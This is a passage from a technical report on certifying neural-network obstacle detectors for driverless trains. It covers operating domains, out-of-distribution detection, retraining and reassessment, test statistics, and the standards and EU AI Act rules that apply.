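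A domain model also has a shorter list than an ODD. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, give the example of rain and darkness. With an ODD, engineers ask whether the system can operate in rain, in darkness, and in both together. A domain model has one entry for rain and one for darkness. The six conditions above would need 24 entries instead of 4,096.

But the shorter list can leave out the combination that causes the failure. A network may cope with rainy days and dry nights, yet fail on rainy nights, when headlights reflect off raindrops on the lens. One compromise is to test every pair of values. The example has 240 such pairs, and each test setting covers 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen settings are enough. At 300 encounters per setting, the team would need about 6,000 encounters, but could still miss failures that depend on a combination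 of three conditions.

A later York paper, *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Josh H, John McD and colleagues, 2025), uses the fact that a railway line, unlike the open road, changes little from day to day. It proposes a separate model for each route, with signals and stations as "milestones" where the train's task changes. The researchers predicted when to apply power or brakes on a simulated line to Newcastle. While the train was cruising, a model that weighted every measurement equally was right 65–75% of the time. Weighting the measurements to suit each task raised this to about 80%, and including the previous control input as well raised it to about 90%.

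A railway professional who knew the route had tuned these weights for the best results, so the model may do worse elsewhere. The experiment also did not test whether a train can detect hazards. SACRED is still an outline, with the details of each step left to later work.

### Eight interviews

The third step of SACRED calls for advice from people who run railways. Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight current or former professionals found through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. Three were drivers, two had helped design routes, and three worked in administration, training or union safety.

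All the participants thought that driving a train is fundamentally different from driving a car. A car driver can react to signals as they appear, but a train driver has to know kilometres in advance where the signals, level crossings and stations are. Learning a new route can take weeks or months. The participants had little wish to see drivers replaced, but they welcomed aids such as a display that helps with reading signals.

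Participants also described hazards that no detector on the train would resolve. One linked ageing embankments to the fatal 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, when a train hit debris washed onto the track. Hunter and colleagues think it would have been impractical to detect the debris early enough. The remedy was proper drainage, which belongs in a model of the railway but not in the list of objects a camera should detect. The same participant pointed out that closing a line also has risks, because some passengers will travel by car instead.

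These answers help identify hazards, but they are not a survey of opinion. The sample was only eight people, two of whom were interviewed together. Members of a drivers' union have an interest in whether trains need drivers. The group included no signallers, although participants stressed how much drivers depend on them. The participants also worked in Britain, so the hazards they identified would need to be checked again for Berlin.

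### Detecting that the train has left its ODD

A train can check some limits of its ODD directly, for example by comparing its speed and position with permitted values or by using lidar to estimate visibility in fog. No simple sensor can check other limits, such as "no unlisted objects on the track". For these, engineers use out-of-distribution detectors, which estimate how far an input differs from the training data.

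Leaving the training data is not the same as leaving the ODD, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out. Their example is a network that reads traffic signs for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside, but the network may have seen too few pictures to recognise it. On a train, the possibilities look like this:

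| Situation | Within the ODD? | Like the training data? | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog thicker than the ODD allows, but present in training images | No | Yes | Visibility measurement |
| Person in an unusual costume | Yes | No | Out-of-distribution detector |
| Shopping trolley, if not on the list of objects | No | No | Out-of-distribution detector |
| Grey concrete slab among grey stones, if not on the list | No | Apparently | Possibly nothing |

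The safe.trAIn project tried PROWL, a detector for unknown objects. A large, general-purpose image network converts each part of a picture into a set of numbers, called features. PROWL stores typical features, or prototypes, for every kind of object in the ODD. It then compares each part of a new picture with these prototypes and marks any part that resembles none of them. It does not need pictures of unknown objects in advance.

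Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.6. A shopping trolley scores 0.3 for "person", 0.4 for "track" and 0.2 for "tree", so PROWL marks it as unknown. The concrete slab scores 0.8 for "track" because it has the colour and texture of the stones around the rails. PROWL marks it as known, although a train could hit it. PROWL measures resemblance, and a dangerous object can resemble a harmless one. The obstacle network may overlook the slab for the same reason, so both can miss the same object.

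In the project's examples, PROWL correctly marked a shopping trolley and a signal box as unknown, since neither was in the ODD. It also marked people as unknown when their pose hid the features it relied on. Zeller shows pictures of these cases but gives no error rates.

False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be, as they do for obstacle detection. At one image a second, limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours would require an error rate of 1 in 360,000 images. A higher tolerance for unusual images reduces false alarms but lets more unknown objects through. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify the rates of false alarms and missed objects in advance instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

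Even then, the measured rate applies only to the unfamiliar objects that testers thought of. Hodge and colleagues also cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data clearly worsened the results. Many of the methods could not tell an unfamiliar object from a familiar one that the network had misclassified.

### Why the model cannot simply keep learning

The French safety authority wants learning frozen before service, which rules out letting a train's network learn immediately from objects it has not seen before. This restriction makes sense because, after any further training, the safety case would no longer describe the network in use.

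Learning on board would also give each train a different network. In a fleet of 100 trains, investigators might have to examine 100 versions after an accident. The network would also rarely get feedback on its errors. If it fails to detect a person who then steps aside, there is no signal to correct it.

A frozen network still becomes outdated. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect developers to retrain it repeatedly because of anomalies in service, changes in the environment or new legal requirements. MLOps is the practice of developing and operating learned software in one continuous cycle. Their "safe" version adds an independent assessment before every release:

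1. Trains in service record unfamiliar situations and possible errors.
2. Developers check and label the new data, then retrain the network away from the trains.
3. They test the network by itself, then with the rest of the software in simulation, and then on the real hardware.
4. The new version runs on trains in "shadow mode", in which it receives real images but controls nothing.
5. It controls a train on a test track.
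6. The developers update the safety case, and an independent assessor examines it.
7. The railway releases the new version and goes on monitoring it.

Railways traditionally release safety software updates months or years apart because reassessment takes a long time. Zeller and colleagues want to automate much of the testing and paperwork so that railways can update the software more often. They present this as a plan with open problems, including how an assessor can reuse earlier results after a change.

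### What one retraining requires

Imagine that lidar on a fleet of trains has repeatedly detected people under umbrellas whom the camera network missed. The developers collect pictures of umbrellas and retrain the network. Some of the old safety case remains valid, but much of it does not:

| Part of the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and the 1% target | Still valid if the train's use has not changed |
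| Failure rates of the computer hardware | Still valid if the hardware is the same |
| ODD | Check that it covers people under umbrellas |
| Training data | Check the new pictures and labels, and keep some pictures for testing only |
| Miss rate and false alarms | Measure again in all conditions, not only with umbrellas |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Test again, and adjust if its idea of "familiar" has changed |
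| Timing and interaction with other software | Test again |
| Assessment | Obtain a new one for the changed system |

The developers have to repeat the old tests because an improvement in one place can cause damage elsewhere. Suppose people under umbrellas make up 1% of encounters, and the old network misses half of them and 0.3% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.003 ≈ 0.80%.

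Retraining cuts the misses under umbrellas to 5% but raises the others to 0.8%. The overall rate is now

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.008 ≈ 0.84%.

The developers have corrected the fault they were working on, but the network is slightly worse. Both versions meet the 1% target, and a test of 300 encounters could not show the difference between them. Either version would probably miss at least one person in such a test, which would then fail to show that the version meets the target. The team would need several thousand encounters to show that a network with a true miss rate of 0.8% is below 1%.

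Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a network will pass by luck. A network that misses exactly 1% of obstacles has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 encounters without an error. If the developers make ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developers would need to record every failed attempt and test the final version on fresh data, because frequent updates would otherwise gradually weaken the evidence they are supposed to renew.

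Shadow mode helps mainly with false alarms. If each train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, 100 trains will meet fewer than 25 in three months, far too few to measure a 1% miss rate. The developers therefore need staged encounters or simulated images. For simulated images, Schnitzer and colleagues require evidence that the network's performance and internal activity are similar to those on real images. The developers would have to produce this evidence again after retraining, because a retrained network may react differently to the same simulation.

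While this work goes on, the trains still run the version that fails to detect people under umbrellas. The railway has to decide whether the lidar provides enough protection in the meantime. If it doesn't, the railway can narrow the ODD, for example by requiring trains to run slowly or carry a driver when it rains.

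## What standards and EU law require of learned software in railways

A railway that retrains a network or narrows its ODD has to justify the change to an assessor, who needs rules to check it against. At the end of 2026, the rules cover almost everything around a learned component, such as its computer and the program that runs it, but very little of what the network has learned.

### What IEC 61508 advises against

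Some engineers read IEC 61508 as ruling out artificial intelligence (AI) above SIL 1. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019), a paper for an international railway safety conference, describes AI as "positively not recommended" above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the same ratings. Both treat the standard's entry on AI as if it covered every use of AI.

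The entry, whose full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is one row in a table of software design techniques. Part 7 of the standard (IEC, 2000) describes using AI to forecast faults, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision while the equipment is running. The description does not mention recognising people or signals. It also assumes that engineers can derive the AI's rules from the specification and check them against it. That assumption fits an expert system, which applies rules written by people, but not a neural network.

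The negative rating refers to a warning elsewhere in the standard that a safety system should normally discard faulty data instead of correcting it, because a correction method can repair only some errors properly. For example, a train that receives a garbled speed limit can discard the message and fall back on a restrictive default. A fault-correcting program might instead use the neighbouring limits and wrongly reconstruct the missing one as 80 km/h.

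The wording therefore supports Braband and Schäbe's view that the entry does not cover a frozen network. According to Lundteigen's university course text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, "not recommended" means that the standard strongly advises against a technique but lets a supplier use it if they can justify it, so the entry is not a ban.

This reading is of limited help to suppliers, because Part 3 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), applies to any software that forms part of a safety-related system. A neural network in such a system is therefore within its scope, and the supplier has to address all the other techniques in the tables, many of which do not suit neural networks.

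ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems, lists the fault-correction entry as under review for a future edition of IEC 61508. The next row in the table, "dynamic reconfiguration", is also under review. It originally referred to moving software to hardware that still works, but the report connects it with robots that adjust their own parameters as they learn. In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still cited the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

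### The railway standards

EN 50128, the older railway software standard, has an entry with the same title and narrow subject. EN 50716, which fully replaced it on 30 October 2026, mentions artificial intelligence but gives no instructions for using it.

The 2026 edition of EN 50129 seems to change little for learned components. CENELEC's draft of November 2024 lists six topics with new requirements or guidance: the reuse of existing systems, software tools, cybersecurity, qualification tests, functions below SIL 1, and electrical insulation. For software, it refers to EN 50716. The draft has an annex on user-programmable chips but no section on trained networks.

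Two of the new topics, reuse and tools, could still matter. The rules on reuse might apply because developers often start with a network that somebody else has trained, as the safe.trAIn project did for its detector of unknown objects. The rules on tools might address Röhrig's criticism that nobody in that project had examined the software used to build the networks. But CENELEC wrote both sets of rules for electronic signalling systems in general, so an assessor would have to decide how they apply to neural networks.

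### Classifying the use and the technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the most detailed official guidance on the subject. As a technical report it contains no binding requirements, and it covers all industries, not only railways. It begins by sorting uses of AI into levels. The railway examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the report:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Railway example |
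|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network reports obstacles to the braking program |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network diagnoses camera faults for maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model drafts part of the braking program |
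| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A language model drafts a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A learned driving program makes ATP brake more or less often |
| D | Isolated from the safety function | A network predicts how crowded each carriage will be |

The report then sorts the technology into three classes. For Class I, existing safety standards are enough. For Class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify methods to cover the rest. For Class III, no suitable methods are known. One component can contain technology from several classes. The library code that multiplies a network's parameters can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

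At level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes. At the other levels, the report has no solution for Class III, and it allows only models that finish learning before they enter service. The French safety authority also concluded that models must finish learning before they enter service.

A network's level depends on the design around it. In Henon's design, a conventional controller must confirm that the track is clear before the train may continue. If that check is reliable whatever path the network proposes, the network's mistakes affect only how often the train stops, so the network could arguably count as level C. In KI-LOK, the checker could only examine what the network had reported. If the same design were used to detect obstacles, the network would remain at level A1, because nothing would catch a person it missed.

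The boundary between Class II and Class III is vague. The report puts the networks in both its worked examples, a car's camera system and a warehouse robot, in Class II because it lists methods for each property they should have. It does not show that these methods reduce the risk enough, and a supplier could make a similar list for almost any network. The classification also does not distinguish between SILs. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on the report, still describes the verification of machine learning in safety-critical systems as an open question.

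### Why code coverage shows so little

A single image can execute most of a network's code, so a record of which code the tests executed shows little about what the network recognises. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains why. In conventional software, the structure of the code partly follows the structure of the problem. A door controller, for example, has one branch for a closed door and another for an open one. If the tests never execute the second branch, the record shows that nobody has tested an open door.

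A neural network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whether the track is empty or somebody is standing on it, because its code has no separate branch for "person". A team could therefore execute all of the code using only pictures of empty track.

The report suggests measuring how well the data cover the hazards instead. Developers check four things:

1. Every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis has matching data.
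2. The test data include all reasonable variations of that situation.
3. There are enough examples of each variation, and they differ enough from one another.
4. The network's answer stays the same when an image changes in ways that should not matter.

For moderately demanding uses, one option is to cover every pair of important risk factors, the compromise described in the previous section. The developers still have to identify the risk factors first.

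### The three stages

Developers of conventional software turn a specification into code. For learned systems, the report instead describes three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and processing new inputs to produce outputs.

At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, break them down into specific topics, find methods for each topic, and set criteria for accepting the results. Together, the criteria have to support an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report's car example uses seven properties. These are four of them, with questions that a railway might ask:

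| Property | Stages | Question for an obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Learning, output | Have the developers defined what counts as a person? |
| Domain shift | Learning, output | Does the network still work after the train gets a new windscreen? |
| Robustness | Data, output | Can a small change in the image make the network miss somebody? |
| Diversity | All three | Do the separate networks make different mistakes? |

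In the car example, two people independently label every image and a third labels a random 10%, so 10,000 images get 21,000 sets of labels. Disagreements reveal careless work and unclear instructions. But if the instructions don't mention people lying on the ground, all three labellers may fail to label them, and comparing their labels won't reveal the omission because the labels will agree.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It was still under development in September 2026, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

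*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, acknowledges that AI development methods differ greatly from those the safety standards recommend. It says suppliers should address the difference with "alternative safety arguments", and warns that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

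### How the EU AI Act reaches trains

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its main technical duties on "high-risk" AI systems, but it treats trains differently from most other products. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues classify many railway applications as high-risk, which is plausible for safety functions. Because of the Act's different treatment of trains, however, this classification does not support their conclusion that strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight apply.

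Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. An obstacle detector on a main-line train would probably meet both conditions.

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, the Act's requirements apply directly. The rail interoperability directive, 2016/797, is in Section B, along with laws on cars, ships and aircraft. Article 2(2) limits what applies to high-risk systems in Section B products to Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109, and Article 112. (Article 57, on supervised test environments, can apply later, once the relevant product law includes the Act's requirements.)

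Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act classifies the system, Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act, and Articles 102 to 109 amend the product laws. Article 106 amends the railway interoperability directive. When the Commission adopts certain detailed rules under that directive that concern AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles requires a train supplier to do anything to its neural network.

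The requirements therefore apply to trains only through later railway rules. This is reasonable, since the railway already has its own approval process and some of the requirements need adapting. Human oversight, for example, means something different on a train without staff. But until such rules exist, a supplier cannot use the Act to find out how good its training data must be.

The Act's other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Railways are not on the list, although other EU laws treat them as critical infrastructure.

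The interoperability directive excludes metros, so they fall outside both routes. A learned obstacle detector on the Copenhagen Metro would probably not count as high-risk under either route, while the same detector on a main-line train would. Metros would still need approval under national safety rules.

Under the original Act, Article 6(1) would apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving the date for Annex I products to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date matters less for trains than for lifts, because the article only classifies the train's detector and does not by itself create duties for its supplier.

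### A SIL 2 obstacle detector

Consider a detector like the one in safe.trAIn, a frozen network on a driverless regional train, with a SIL 2 target. Suppose the function may fail dangerously 9 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour and the supplier reserves 10⁻⁷ of this for hardware. That leaves 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the network's mistakes. If the train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the network may miss

8 × 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 = 0.8%

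of obstacles. By the 3/n rule, 375 independent and representative encounters without a miss would support that figure.

The supplier can base the target and the hardware share on existing rules. Those rules don't cover allotting part of the rate to the network, because EN 50126 leaves systematic failures out of the calculation. No railway standard specifies how to turn the network's share into a miss rate, or which 375 encounters would count as representative. The table sorts the safety case by what the supplier can rely on. "Requirement" includes the railway standards that suppliers normally follow to obtain approval.

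| Part of the safety case | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and tolerable failure rate | Common safety method, EN 50126 | Requirement |
| Computer hardware | EN 50129 | Requirement |
| Program that runs the network | EN 50716 | Requirement |
| Independent assessment | Common safety method, EN 50129 | Requirement |
| Description of operating conditions | DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Guidance |
| Training data and labels | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance |
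| Ending learning before service | ISO/IEC TR 5469, EPSF's note | Guidance |
| Share of the failure rate for the network's mistakes | None | Nothing |
| Number and choice of test encounters | None | Nothing |
| Human oversight and record-keeping under the AI Act | Future railway rules | No direct requirement |

UL 4600 would add a checklist for the safety argument, but it sets no failure rate either.

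Approval is still possible despite the last rows. The law allows a supplier to estimate the risk explicitly, and an assessor may accept a good argument without a specific rule behind it. But the supplier cannot know in advance what will be enough. The assessor can cite a clause in EN 50129 if the hardware analysis omits a single-fault check, but the two sides have only their own judgement to decide whether 375 encounters are too few or too similar, as TÜV Rheinland found when it examined safe.trAIn's thresholds.

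### Whether any learned component has approval

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, wrote in September 2026 that railways use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical. They blame strict standards and regulations.

The projects in earlier sections fit this statement. They led to prototypes, simulations and controlled trials, but none ended with permission to carry passengers or freight in normal service while relying on a learned component for safety.

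Driverless operation alone does not disprove the statement. Erskine and Milburn describe AutoHaul, which the mining company Rio Tinto uses to run iron ore trains in a remote part of Western Australia. Australia's rail safety regulator accepted the safety case for running them at GoA 4 on open track, although the project had not solved every problem of watching the line ahead. The approval shows that a regulator may accept a driverless train where few people come near the track, but not that it would trust a neural network to detect them.

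The same paper reports that the French operator SNCF hoped to run fully autonomous trains by 2025 and Germany's Deutsche Bahn aimed for driverless operation by 2023. Alstom's specialists would probably have known if either had put a learned obstacle detector into normal service by then.

This evidence is still indirect, because a supplier's account is not an official record. Authorities such as EPSF also approve whole vehicles or installations rather than individual models, so a learned component might not appear prominently in the approval that covers it.

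The statement is too broad if "AI" includes programs with rules written by people. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues themselves cite a 1991 paper by Klein on an expert system in Elektra, an Austrian interlocking. The expert system checks the main computer's commands before they take effect. IEC lists this arrangement as a "safety bag", an independent monitor that ensures the main computer's actions are safe, though "not necessarily correct". Engineers could inspect every rule in Elektra's monitor, which they cannot do with a neural network.

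The boundary of "not safety-critical" is also not always clear. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe neural networks that help predict faults in track circuits and point machines. These networks only advise maintenance staff, who can also inspect the equipment themselves. But if a railway inspects its track circuits less often because a network predicts few faults, a fault that the network misses could leave a train undetected, as a faulty track circuit did at Fort Totten.
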